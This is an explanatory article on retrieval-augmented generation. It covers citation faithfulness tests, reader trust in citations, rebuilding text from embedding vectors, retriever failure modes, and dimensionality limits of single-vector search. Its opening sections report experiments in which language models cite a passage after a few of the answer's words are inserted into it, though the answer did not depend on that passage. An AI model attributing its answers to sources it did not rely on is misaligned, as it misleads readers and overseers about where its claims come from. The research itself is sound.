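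The experiment also covered only one model and one set of questions. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated it with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model, on four sets of questions. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. When they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon instead.

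Khan and Bhuyan also measured how often the model cited each passage without the added words, and subtracted this from the rate with them.

| Passage that received the words | Command R+ | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved but not cited | 57% | 3% to 15% |
| Cited for another statement | 55% | 11% to 20% |
| Unrelated to the question | 12% | 2% to 11% |

The smaller model's lower rates don't necessarily mean it is more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could cite the altered passage only by dropping its original citation. Command R+ can cite several passages for one phrase, so it could add the altered passage and keep its original citation. Khan and Bhuyan also included cases where the new answer differed from the original, which Wallat and colleagues left out.

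The comparison without added words was essential for passages that the model had already cited for another statement. When Khan and Bhuyan counted a citation anywhere in the answer, the model cited the altered passage in 79% to 90% of cases. These high rates alone don't show post-rationalization, because the rate was 100% even without the added words, as they had selected only passages that the answer already cited. Wallat and colleagues describe counting only citations for the phrase they had moved, so their 55% may not have this flaw.

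A more favourable interpretation of both experiments is that the model may be following the instruction to cite a passage that contains its answer, since the altered passage now contains those words. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but didn't check by hand how often it applied. This explanation is weak for the Joker example, because "Heath Ledger plays the" omits the character's name, but it is more plausible where the added words contain most of the claim.

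They also tested three research agents that other developers had built from the same Qwen model using reinforcement learning, a training method that in this case rewarded mainly correct final answers. Two of the agents moved their citations about as often as the original model. The third did so slightly more often, though the difference was statistically significant on only one set of questions. The tests could have missed changes of less than about seven percentage points, and the agents had to work from five fixed passages instead of searching for themselves. Still, one would expect this result when the reward doesn't depend on the citations.

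### Removing passages to see what changes

Another way to test reliance is to remove a passage and see whether the answer becomes less likely. The 2020 system by Lewis and colleagues calculated each passage's contribution as part of its design, but a generator that processes all its passages in one prompt doesn't. *ContextCite*, published in 2024 by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, estimates these contributions by removing parts of the retrieved text and measuring how the answer's probability changes.

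The method first records the generator's original answer. It then removes random groups of passages or sentences from the input and calculates the probability p that the generator would give the same answer from what is left. After several such runs, it fits a formula to the results:

ln(p/(1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here v₁ is 1 if the first passage stays in the input and 0 if it doesn't, and likewise for the others. The weight w₁ estimates how much the first passage contributes to the answer, and b accounts for what the generator can do without any passages. The fitting method tends to set most weights to zero, since an answer usually depends on only a few sources.

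Removing random groups of passages works better than removing one at a time when two passages contain the same fact. Suppose the generator answers "Sala Baker" with a probability of 0.95 if it has either of two passages about Baker, and 0.30 if it has neither. Removing only one has no effect, so testing passages one at a time would make it look as if neither matters. An ordinary least-squares fit to the log-odds of the answer, using all four combinations of the two passages, gives each a weight of about 1.9.

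The main drawback of these methods is the extra computation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that about 32 extra runs per answer can be enough. Each run only scores an existing answer, which is faster than writing a new one. In *AttriBoT* (2024), Liu, Kandpal and Raffel made removing single sources more than 300 times faster by reusing calculations, testing groups of sources first and using a smaller model in place of the large one. These shortcuts can make the estimates less exact. The methods also need the probabilities that the generator assigns to its words, which outsiders often can't get from a commercial product.

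A high weight shows that a passage affected the answer, but not that the passage supports the answer. Farahani and Johansson's passage about Milan being famous in Sweden would get a high weight for the answer "Milan", even though it doesn't mention a capital. A developer could use the weights to find the passage that caused an error, but a reader would still need a separate test of whether a passage supports the answer.

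A low weight is harder to interpret, because a generator that learned the answer in training may still give it when the passage is removed, even if it originally copied the answer from the passage. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that inputs and outputs alone can't reveal whether a citation is faithful. It uses activation patching, which replaces some of a model's internal values during a run and measures the effect on the output. This can identify the parts of the network that influence citations, but it requires full access to the model.

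Removing text can also help train models to cite better. In *SelfCite* (2025), Chuang and colleagues rewarded a model for citing sentences if its statement became less likely without them and stayed likely with only them. This raised a combined score for citation precision and recall by up to 5.3 points on a test with long documents. Khan and Bhuyan propose a similar method that penalizes citations that move when someone adds a few words to another passage.

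### What readers do with citations

A citation can be useful even if the generator added it after writing the answer, because the reader can still check whether the passage supports the answer. A historian who remembers a date may look up a reference for it before publishing, and this is fine as long as the reference gives that date. Similarly, a reader who opens the Baker passage and finds that Baker played Sauron has evidence for the answer, however the generator came to write it.

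Reliance matters more to others, such as a company that corrects a wrong document and needs to know which answers depended on it. Wolters Kluwer's claim that clinicians can see how an answer was formed also requires that the answer relied on the documents it cites. Wallat and colleagues add that legal and medical documents can be hard to check, so readers depend more on the system having used them properly.

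The defence of citations added afterwards also assumes that someone checks them, and most readers don't. Chapekis and Lieb of the Pew Research Center analysed Americans' browsing records in 2025 and found that people clicked a link in a Google AI summary on about 1% of visits to pages with a summary. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The two figures are compatible, because a person who sometimes opens sources may still ignore most of them.

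Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, measured both checking and trust. They invited 303 people to ask ChatGPT ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, while others saw one or five. For some of those who saw citations, the links came from other people's questions and were unrelated to the answer.

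Participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.8%. This count is generous because moving the mouse over a citation to see its web address counted as a check, even if the participant didn't open the page. People who checked tended to trust the answer less, perhaps because they were already doubtful.

Relevant citations raised trust by about 0.39 points, and five citations raised it no more than one did. But none of them could have influenced the answer, because the program searched Google for suitable pages only after ChatGPT had written its reply.

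Citations raised trust ratings by about 0.40 points over no citations, and making the citations random reduced this gain by 0.27 points, to about 0.13. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but their evidence for this is weak. Individual ratings typically varied by more than two points, and each group had only about 900 to 1,100 ratings, so a difference of 0.13 could easily be due to chance.

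*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) provides stronger evidence from an experiment with 4,927 participants, a representative sample of American adults. The participants saw responses from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Some saw references with the responses and others did not. Among those who saw references, Li and Aral varied whether the links were valid or were broken, invalid or invented.

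In Li and Aral's study, references significantly increased trust in a response and willingness to share it with a friend. Invalid references had the same effect as valid ones. The increase in trust was significant for questions about inflation, police oversight and jobs lost to AI, but not for the other six, including those about vaccines and healthcare. Highlighting text to show where the model had high or low confidence lowered trust, even when the highlighting included high-confidence text. A company that wants people to trust its product therefore has more reason to add references than to show uncertainty.

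References encouraged some checking. Participants who saw references clicked more and spent more time on the results than participants who saw the same responses without them. But they trusted responses with invalid references as much as responses with valid ones.

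## What does a passage's vector keep and what does it lose?

Readers can check a citation only if the retriever found the passage, and the retriever can miss a passage when the detail that matters doesn't affect its score. Researchers often call this "information loss", a term that covers three separate problems.

Suppose an article about Sala Baker mentions a birthplace, and someone asks where Baker was born. The search can miss the birthplace for any of three reasons:

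- The vector no longer holds it. Nobody could work out the birthplace from the passage's 768 numbers by any method.
- The vector holds it, but the score doesn't reflect it. A program could recover the birthplace from the numbers, yet the inner product with the question's vector is about the same with or without it.
- The passage never contained it. The system cut the article before that sentence, so the birthplace is in another passage or in none.

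If the vector no longer holds the birthplace, a larger vector might help. If the vector holds it but the score doesn't reflect it, the encoders need different training. Neither change helps if the sentence that gives the birthplace is outside the passage.

### Room for the whole passage

A 100-word passage has about 600 characters and takes up 4,800 bits as plain text. A good compression program can reduce that to about 1,200 bits, or about 2 bits per character. A DPR vector takes up 24,576 bits, enough to hold the plain text about five times or the compressed text about twenty times.

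With each number stored in 8 bits, the vector would still take 6,144 bits, more than the plain text. It would be smaller than the compressed passage only at 1 bit per number, or 768 bits in total.

A very long text, however, can contain more information than any encoder could fit into the vector. The Qwen3 encoders accept about 32,000 word pieces, which is roughly 24,000 words or 144,000 characters. Even compressed, a text of that length needs about 288,000 bits, while the largest Qwen3 vector has 4,096 numbers of 32 bits each, or 131,072 bits.

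For a 100-word passage, though, limited storage doesn't force the vector to lose anything. The more likely cause is training, which rewards an encoder only for what separates the right passage from the wrong ones in the training questions. Most of the wrong passages in a DPR batch are about other subjects, so capturing the subject is usually enough. If no training question depends on a detail, keeping it in the vector doesn't lower the training loss. Some of the detail may survive anyway because BERT's representation already reflected it, but training doesn't make the inner product respond to it.

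### Turning vectors back into text

Researchers can test how much a vector holds by trying to rebuild the text from it. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) trained a language model to guess the text behind a vector and then correct the guess until the guess's vector matched the original. They used vectors from GTR-base, an encoder whose vectors have 768 numbers, like DPR's. They exactly rebuilt 92% of a set of Wikipedia texts, each 32 word pieces (about 24 words) long.

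One text described Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born in Ebingen on 25 August 1954. The second guess had the right name, profession and year of birth, but it gave the date as 18 August and the town as "Egeland". Even with these errors, the guess's vector had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the original's. The fourth guess matched the text exactly.

The vector therefore contained the date and the town, but getting them wrong barely changed it. A vector can hold a detail that has little effect on a search, because two passages that differ only in a date or a town may get almost the same score for every question.

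Seputis and Langerak (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the test on Wikipedia texts and rebuilt 94% of them exactly. With vectors from OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, Morris and colleagues had rebuilt 60.9% of texts of about 32 word pieces, but only 8.0% of texts averaging 81. Seputis and Langerak got a similar result for the longer texts, 8.1%. They couldn't repeat the test on the short texts because the model that rebuilt them was never made public. The model for longer texts rebuilt only 4.8% of the short ones, so a low figure can reflect the limits of the rebuilding model rather than information missing from the vector.

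Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied the method to newer commercial encoders. They used texts of only 60 to 80 characters and ignored differences in capitalization and stray spaces. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they rebuilt 47.4% of health-related instructions, 24.5% of general instructions and 14.4% of Wikipedia texts.

These rates are low partly because Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five corrections and followed only one candidate text at a time. With GTR-base, they rebuilt 9.0% of Wikipedia texts. In the 2023 test, Morris and colleagues rebuilt 40.6% with 50 corrections, and 92% when they also followed several candidates at once.

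The rates may be too high in another respect, because a model that knows English can guess much of a sentence that begins "What are the symptoms of". Elaasar and Lopes did not test the model without the vector to measure how much it guessed. Passwords are a partial check because they follow few patterns of ordinary English. Seputis and Langerak rebuilt 36% of passwords rated easy, such as "sandy13", and 4% of those rated hard, so at least some of the exact wording must come from the vector.

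All these results look better because the texts are short. A DPR passage has about 130 word pieces, four times as many as the texts behind the 92%, but its vector is no larger. For texts averaging 95 word pieces, the reconstructions by Morris and colleagues scored 73 out of 100 for word overlap with the original, and those by Seputis and Langerak scored only 53.

Exact matching exaggerates the decline, since one wrong word piece makes the whole text count as a failure. If a model got each word piece right 97% of the time, independently of the others, it would rebuild 38% of texts with 32 word pieces but only 8% of texts with 81. Still, the evidence for a full passage is much weaker than the headline figure suggests. It shows that vectors can keep much of a passage's wording, but not that they keep all of it.

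A passage's meaning is easier to recover from its vector than its wording. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025), in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, developed a method that reconstructs text from its vector without separate training for each encoder. On texts of 32 word pieces, it reached a word overlap of 50 to 60. From the vector of an email about St. Lucie County and printing a picture, it produced ungrammatical text that still mentioned St. Lucie, the printing and the money the picture was making.

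### Rare names

Search uses far less of the information in a vector than these methods can extract, as simple questions about little-known people show. In *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021) used 24 templates to turn Wikidata facts into questions such as "Where was Arve Furset born?", with up to 1,000 facts per template. They measured top-20 accuracy, with DPR trained only on Natural Questions.

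| Question | DPR | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of …? | 77.3% | 90.6% |
| Who is … married to? | 35.6% | 89.7% |
| Where was … born? | 25.4% | 75.3% |
| Who is …'s child? | 19.2% | 85.0% |
| Average of all 24 templates | 49.7% | 72.0% |

DPR failed on half of these questions. Their rare names suit BM25, but people do ask questions like these. DPR did well on the best-known subjects and much worse on obscure ones, and it did better on names that had appeared in its training questions.

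Sciavolino and colleagues then trained DPR further on up to 8,000 birthplace questions, none of which shared a name with the test questions. Accuracy on birthplaces rose from 25.4% to 73.9%, close to BM25. The vectors still had 768 numbers, so their size had not caused the failure.

Retraining only the question encoder raised accuracy by 20 points to 45.4%, so the passage vectors must already have held details that the old question vectors had not brought out. Retraining only the passage encoder raised accuracy to 72.8%, which suggests that most of the problem lay in the passage vectors. Before retraining, the vectors of passages that answer birthplace questions lay close together, which made them hard to tell apart with an inner product. Afterwards they were more spread out.

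Training on birthplace questions improved DPR's accuracy on them but lowered its accuracy on Natural Questions from 80.1% to 62.8%. Training on both kinds of question gave 70.8% on Natural Questions but only 52.0% on birthplace questions.

A more general remedy is to train a dense retriever to imitate keyword search. *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (2021) reports that two such retrievers reached 68.4% and 69.4% on the same set of questions without training on it, compared with 56.6% for DPR and 70.8% for BM25. These figures average over questions instead of templates. A single vector can therefore represent rare names well enough for search if the retriever is trained to preserve them.

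### Negation

A word such as "not" can reverse the meaning of a passage while leaving its subject unchanged. NevIR tests retrievers on such reversals with pairs of texts that differ only in a negation, as in "The box is locked" and "The box is unlocked". Each pair has two questions, one for each text, and a retriever passes only if it ranks the right text first for both. Random ranking would pass 25% of the time, and people pass every time.

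van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, found that DPR passed 6.5% of the time. This is below chance because DPR doesn't choose at random. A retriever that takes no account of the negation tends to rank the same text first for both questions, and so fails the pair. Keyword search did even worse, at 2.0%, so dense retrieval didn't introduce this weakness.

Larger encoders did better but still poorly. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large passed 22.6% of the time, and GritLM-7B, an encoder with 7 billion weights that can also generate text, passed 39.0%. The language model o3-mini, which processed the question and both texts together, passed 77.3%.

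Training on negation raises an encoder's score on NevIR, but it can make ordinary search worse. One small encoder rose from 11.1% to 50.1% on NevIR, while its ranking score on MS MARCO ended at 0.06 out of 1. Van den Elsen and colleagues kept 48.9% on NevIR with a ranking score of 0.20 by stopping the training at a better point. The encoder also didn't improve on questions that exclude something, such as which flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands, so it had apparently learned the patterns of one test rather than negation in general.

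### Numbers

Numbers cause similar trouble. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, wrote 1,000 questions about finance, each with two answers that differ only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", the right answer gives an investor a 20% stake and the wrong one a 5% stake. The 13 encoders they tested scored the right answer higher only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

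Even the largest Qwen3 encoder scored only 53.7% on the basic version of the test, which uses whole numbers up to 999. It scored 69.2% on simple decimals such as 0.8, but 52.3% on four-digit numbers.

The encoders were also much more accurate on questions that asked for a value above a threshold than on those that asked for one below it. An encoder that always scored the larger number higher would get every "above" question right and every "below" question wrong, for an average accuracy of 50%. The overall figure may therefore hide a bias toward larger numbers.

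The words around a number seem to weaken its effect on a passage's vector. Deng and colleagues put every number from 1 to 1,000 into the same sentence about a shareholder and encoded each version with the Qwen3 encoder. The vectors for neighbouring numbers were almost identical, and much more alike than when they encoded the numbers alone. Accuracy generally rose when they removed most of the context from the test questions.

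This test is harder than finding a number, because to match "over 15%" with "20%", the encoders have to capture that 20 is greater than 15 without processing the two texts together. Retrieval might work better when the question repeats the exact figure in the passage. The test also uses single invented sentences, so it doesn't establish an error rate for financial search. But questions with thresholds are common in finance and medicine, and these results suggest that vector scores alone are a poor way to answer them.

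### Short passages and early matches

An encoder can also give a passage too much credit for its form. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, built pairs of texts that differed in one respect and compared their scores for 250 questions. In these pairs both texts contained the answer, so an ideal retriever would have little reason to favour either. They tested six encoders of about BERT's size and found four tendencies:

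- Shorter texts scored higher than longer ones with the same evidence.
- Evidence scored higher at the beginning of a text than further down.
- Names scored higher when the text spelled them exactly as the question did, for example "Seyhun" instead of "Houshang Seyhoun".
- Texts that repeated the name in the question scored higher than texts that mentioned it once.

Each tendency is reasonable up to a point, because a short text with the answer is more clearly about the question than a long one, and encyclopaedia articles put important facts first. But these features can affect a passage's score more than whether it contains the answer.

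To test this, Fayyaz and colleagues combined several of them. For example, for a question about the publisher of *Assassin's Creed Unity*, one text repeated the game's title and added that it had received mixed reviews. The other had a sentence stating that Ubisoft published the game, surrounded by eight sentences from an unrelated text about a town in Nigeria. Each of the six encoders chose the text with the answer in at most 2.4% of cases. ReasonIR-8B, a larger encoder trained for questions that require reasoning, chose it in 8.0%.

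Unrelated text can have this effect because everything in a passage contributes to one vector. Some encoders average the numbers for all the word pieces. In a simplified case, suppose the sentence with the answer would score 9 by itself and each of the eight unrelated sentences would score 0. The whole passage would then average 1 and rank well below a passage without the answer whose sentences all score 5.

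Ordinary articles don't surround a fact about a video game with sentences about a Nigerian town, and a retriever could reasonably rank such a mixture low. Fayyaz and colleagues designed these pairs to be as difficult as possible, so real searches will fail far less often. ColBERT, which keeps a vector for each word piece, selected the right text in only 7.6% of cases, so the single vector isn't the only cause of the failures.

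DPR avoids some of these problems. Nearly all its passages are 100 words long, so differences in length hardly matter, and each starts with a title, which puts the subject's name first. But a fact near the end of a passage may still affect the vector less than one near the beginning.

### Do newer encoders still fail?

The tests of negation, numbers and distracting text all included newer encoders, most of them built on language models with billions of weights. The table compares the newer encoders with ones of about BERT's size.

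| Test | Chance | BERT-sized encoders | Larger encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation, both questions right | 25% | 6.5% to 11.1% | 11.8% to 39.0% |
| Numbers, right answer scores higher | 50% | 51% on average | 56% on average |
| Answer scores higher than distracting text | 50% | 0.4% to 2.4% | 8.0% |

The larger encoders did better on all three tests, but none came close to solving them. Two of them, each with 7 billion weights, passed the negation test 13.0% and 39.0% of the time, so training appears to matter more than size.

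These results date from 2025, and encoders released since then, such as Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 family, may do better. Progress on rare names is harder to judge because the 2021 tests covered only DPR and another early retriever. Newer encoders train on far more varied questions, which should help, given how much DPR gained from a few thousand examples.

### Blind spots that can be predicted

Ideally, a company would know before anyone asks a question which documents its search is likely to miss. Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *With Argus Eyes*, tried to predict this from the vectors alone. They took a large random sample of people, places and other subjects that have both a Wikidata entry and a Wikipedia article, and used Wikidata to find subjects related to each one, such as Romanesque architecture for a church called St. Martin's.

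They then used the first paragraph about Romanesque architecture as the query and placed the paragraph about the church among 799 paragraphs on subjects with no direct link to Romanesque architecture. The church counted as found if its paragraph ranked in the top 50. They repeated this for every subject related to the church, and the church's score was the share of searches that found it. Random ranking would give an average score of 0.06.

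For Contriever, the average was only about 0.11. Newer encoders such as ReasonIR-8B scored considerably higher, but each of the eight retrievers repeatedly missed certain subjects. The vectors of these subjects tended to lie in particular regions of the vector space, so the misses were not just random.

Taghavi and colleagues next trained a small model for each retriever to predict a subject's score from its vector. The correlation between predicted and actual scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.78, with Qwen3 Embedding at the top. A straight-line fit to the predictions therefore explains about 41% to 61% of the variation in actual scores. The predictions are accurate enough to pick out documents for a closer look, but not to tell whether a search will find a particular document.

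The scores don't measure how often real questions fail. A paragraph about an architectural style isn't a question, and a good search engine might rightly rank other pages above the one about a particular church. The researchers also took each vector from the part of the paragraph that names the subject, whereas a normal search uses one vector for the whole passage. A company would need to test the predictions on its own users' questions.

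Some evidence suggests that the predictions are useful. When Taghavi and colleagues added background text about the subjects they had flagged, rankings improved on three other sets of questions, with scores for the first ten results rising by an average of 4.5 points out of 100.

### Where the document was cut

An encoder can't capture a fact that isn't in its input. How serious this is depends on whether the system splits a document or truncates it.

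If the system splits the document, the rest of the text goes into other passages, each with its own vector. A fact in one of these passages is still in the index, but it may be separated from the context needed to match it to a question. Suppose the first passage of an article about Baker names *The Lord of the Rings*, and the second mentions an injury "during the filming". The title in front of the second passage identifies Baker, but nothing in the passage identifies the film. A search for injuries on the set of *The Lord of the Rings* may therefore miss the second passage, however good the encoder is.

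If a document is longer than the encoder accepts and the software drops the excess, the dropped text has no vector. Morris and colleagues limited the texts in their search tests to 32 word pieces, much less than the usual length in some of the collections. They say this is why their search scores were lower than those normally reported for the same encoder. They didn't run the tests with full texts, so the size of the loss is unclear.

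Longer passages would separate fewer facts from their context but dilute the evidence more, so the best length depends on the documents and the questions people ask about them.

### Smaller vectors

Companies with large collections also shrink their vectors. Like Ponel and colleagues, Seputis and Langerak found that storing each number in 8 bits barely affects search. Seputis and Langerak also tried to rebuild the texts from the smaller vectors.

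| Collection | Search score, 32 bits | Search score, 8 bits | Rebuilding score, 32 bits | Rebuilding score, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArguAna | 0.281 | 0.281 | 59.1 | 19.0 |
| FiQA | 0.207 | 0.206 | 38.5 | 16.0 |
| NFCorpus | 0.246 | 0.245 | 63.1 | 20.7 |
| Quora | 0.844 | 0.844 | 35.9 | 27.3 |
| SciFact | 0.261 | 0.256 | 56.6 | 24.2 |

The search score runs from 0 to 1. The rebuilding score runs from 0 to 100 and measures the runs of words that the rebuilt text shares with the original. Rounding the numbers in the vectors made the original wording much harder to recover but barely changed the search rankings. Search evidently relies on coarse differences between vectors rather than the fine ones needed to rebuild a text.

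Even so, the 8-bit vectors may retain the wording. They still have more bits than are needed to encode the texts, and the model that rebuilt the texts was trained only on unrounded vectors. A model trained on rounded vectors might rebuild them more accurately.

Search becomes less accurate as vectors are shortened. In *Geometric Structure Predicts Per-Example Neighborhood Loss Under PCA Truncation*, Loganathan, Anand and Arivazhagan (2026) shortened a small encoder's vectors from 384 numbers to 128, 64 and 32 using principal component analysis, which recombines the numbers and keeps the combinations that vary most across the collection. On SciFact, a collection of scientific abstracts, the search score fell by 0.034, 0.105 and 0.192, respectively.

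An average score can hide how much the results for individual questions change. With 128 numbers per vector, the average score fell by only 0.034, but about 22% of the texts in the top ten changed. With 32 numbers, about half changed. Some of the new texts may be as good as the ones they replaced, which would explain why the score fell less than the overlap.

On SciFact, shortening vectors to 64 or 32 numbers also did less damage to questions with many close neighbours in the collection than to questions in sparser regions. Loganathan and colleagues didn't find this pattern at 32 numbers on NFCorpus, a medical collection tested with a different encoder, so a lack of close neighbours can't yet be treated as a general warning sign. A company that wants to shorten its vectors would do better to compare the results question by question, especially for the rare names and exact figures its users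 search for.

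## Does the number of dimensions limit which passages can be found?

Shortening vectors makes search less accurate, which raises the question of whether even the full length is enough. DPR represents each of 21 million passages as a vector of 768 numbers, one for each dimension. This is enough only if, for every set of k passages, some question vector ranks exactly those k first. Otherwise, some sets of relevant passages cannot be retrieved as the top k, however well the encoders are trained.

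With two dimensions, some pairs of passages cannot be retrieved together. If four passages, A, B, C and D, lie around a circle in that order, and a question vector is a direction from the centre, the two passages nearest to it are always neighbours on the circle. Some question vector will retrieve A and B as the top two, or B and C, but none will retrieve A and C. Only four of the six possible pairs can be retrieved. More dimensions allow more combinations, but it is hard to work out how many dimensions a large corpus needs.

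### Counting the question vectors that fit

In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) proved a minimum for the number of dimensions. In the 2026 version of their proof, all vectors have length 1, and the lowest-scoring of the k wanted passages must outscore the highest-scoring unwanted one by at least 2γ, where γ is the margin. Without a margin, rounding the numbers or slightly rewording a passage could change the ranking.

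The proof counts how many question vectors fit into the space:

1. Take two different sets of k passages, S and T, with question vectors u_S and u_T. Some passage i is in S but not in T, and some passage j is in T but not in S. With u_S, passage i outscores j by at least 2γ, and with u_T, passage j outscores i by at least 2γ. Adding the two inequalities gives (u_S − u_T) · (v_i − v_j) ≥ 4γ, where v_i and v_j are the passage vectors.
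2. An inner product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths. Since v_i and v_j have length 1, their difference has length at most 2, so u_S − u_T must have length at least 2γ. Any two question vectors are therefore at least 2γ apart.
3. Draw a ball of radius γ around each question vector. These balls don't overlap, and they all lie inside one ball of radius 1 + γ around the origin.
4. In d dimensions, the volume of a ball is proportional to its radius to the power d. The large ball therefore has room for at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d small ones, which equals (1 + 1/γ)^d.

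There are C(n, k) ways to choose k passages from n, and each choice needs its own question vector. So C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d, or

d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ).

Weller and colleagues use a margin of 0.1, which they describe as roughly standard in practice. At that margin, each extra dimension multiplies the number of question vectors that can fit by at most 11. There are about 10^128 ways to choose 20 of DPR's 21 million passages, so the minimum is about 123 dimensions. DPR has 768, although it doesn't scale its vectors to length 1 as the proof assumes. Exceeding the minimum doesn't prove that 768 dimensions are enough.

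Most of those 10^128 sets are random collections of unrelated passages that nobody will ever ask for. But Weller and colleagues argue that users can join almost any documents with a word like "or", as in "Novels from 1849 or George Sand novels", a query from the QUEST test collection. They also point out that tests cover very few of the possible sets. QUEST has 3,357 queries, while its 325,000 documents can form about 7 × 10^91 sets of 20.

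### Tuning the vectors directly

Weller and colleagues tested how strict the limit is without using text. They gave every passage and every possible pair of passages a random vector, then adjusted the vectors directly, using the same type of loss as DPR, until the two passages in each pair ranked first for that pair's vector. They took this experiment as a best case for any encoder, because an encoder has to produce its vectors from text.

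"On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval" tests vectors of different lengths by adding passages until some pair can no longer be retrieved as the top two results. With 12 numbers per vector, the method handled all pairs from 46 passages and failed at 47. With 45 numbers, it failed at 626. A cubic curve fitted to these results and extended to the lengths that real encoders use suggests that vectors with 768 numbers could handle all pairs from about 1.7 million passages, and vectors with 4,096 numbers about 250 million. DPR's corpus is about 12 times larger than the 768-number limit. But the extrapolation is long, from 45 numbers to 768, and it assumes that the training method found the best possible vectors.

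### Who likes Hawaiian pizza?

Weller and colleagues also wrote a plain-English version of the problem, a test called LIMIT. Each of its 50,000 short texts lists things that an invented person likes, such as Hawaiian pizza and sports cars. Each of its 1,000 questions asks who likes a particular thing, and exactly two texts answer it.

Each question has two right texts, all drawn from the same 46. Those 46 texts form 1,035 pairs, and the questions use nearly all of the pairs, so each question shares one of its right texts with about 85 others. Questions in the Natural Questions test set share no relevant passages, by Weller and colleagues' measure.

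The table gives recall at 100 on the full collection, and recall at 2 on a small version with only the 46 texts.

| Retriever | Numbers per vector | Recall at 100, 50,000 texts | Recall at 2, 46 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | 4,096 | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| GritLM-7B | 4,096 | 12.9% | 38.4% |
| Gemini Embedding | 3,072 | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 8.3% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 4,096 | 4.8% | 19.0% |
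| Arctic Embed | 1,024 | 3.3% | 19.4% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | one vector per word piece | 54.8% | 83.5% |
| BM25 | none | 93.6% | 97.8% |

All six single-vector encoders missed more than 80% of the right texts, even when they returned 100 texts per question. The texts are not hard to understand. When Weller and colleagues gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro a smaller version of the test, with 46 texts and all 1,000 questions in one prompt, it answered every question correctly.

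BM25 does well because the right texts contain the thing in the question word for word. When Weller and colleagues replaced the liked things in the 46 texts with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89% and ended below the scores of most of the single-vector encoders. The Qwen3 encoder's score fell by 38.9%.

Weller and colleagues attribute the poor results mainly to the number of dimensions, since recall fell when they shortened the vectors. This is weak evidence about what a vector of that length could do, because shortening a trained vector removes whatever the encoder stored in the missing part. The four encoders with 4,096-dimensional vectors also scored from 4.8% to 18.9%, so something other than length must account for much of the difference.

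Two results from Weller and colleagues also suggest that the number of dimensions does not explain the encoders' failure on the small version of the test. The pairs from 46 texts fit into 12 dimensions when the vectors are tuned directly, and every encoder in the table has at least 1,024. An encoder trained on the test questions themselves reached a recall at 2 of 85.5% with only 32 dimensions. When it was trained on similar questions about other things, recall at 10 stayed below 3%, even with 1,024 dimensions. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that the failure on the small version suggests other weaknesses in the encoders' design, but they still argue that vectors of any fixed length would fail a large enough test of this kind.

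### Five numbers for any pair

If relevant passages can outscore the rest by any margin, however small, the number of dimensions needed doesn't depend on the size of the corpus. S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, cite older mathematical work showing that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough to retrieve any set of k passages. That is 5 dimensions for pairs and 41 for sets of 20. They conclude that the number of dimensions alone can't explain the failures on LIMIT.

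The construction assigns each passage a different number t and gives it the vector (1, t, t², …, t^(2k)). The inner product of this vector with a question vector (a₀, a₁, a₂, …) is a₀ + a₁t + a₂t² + …, a polynomial of degree 2k. Such a polynomial can change sign up to 2k times, so its coefficients can be chosen to make it positive for any k passages and negative for all the others.

For k = 1, suppose five passages are at t = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The question vector (−8.75, 6, −1) scores 0.25 with the passage at 3, −0.75 with those at 2 and 4, and −3.75 with those at 1 and 5. Adding a million passages along the line would require no more dimensions, but the passages would have to be closer together, so the gaps in score would shrink.

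Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, calculated how small the gaps can get. For 50,000 texts and k = 2, their analysis of this construction guarantees a margin of only about 7 × 10^−21. A 32-bit number has about seven significant digits, so rounding would erase a margin that small. Other arrangements may do better, but the bound that Weller and colleagues proved limits the margin to about 0.015 for any arrangement of that many texts in five dimensions.

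Weller and colleagues included a bound without a margin in the first version of their paper, but have since moved it to an appendix, where they note that it depends only on k. The useful question is therefore how many dimensions a workable margin requires.

### The best possible margin

Adding dimensions cannot raise the margin indefinitely. If all the passage vectors are perpendicular to one another, the best question vector for a set of k passages points equally towards all k. Because it has length 1, it scores 1/√k with each of them and 0 with the rest. The gap is therefore 1/√k, and the margin is half that, 1/(2√k).

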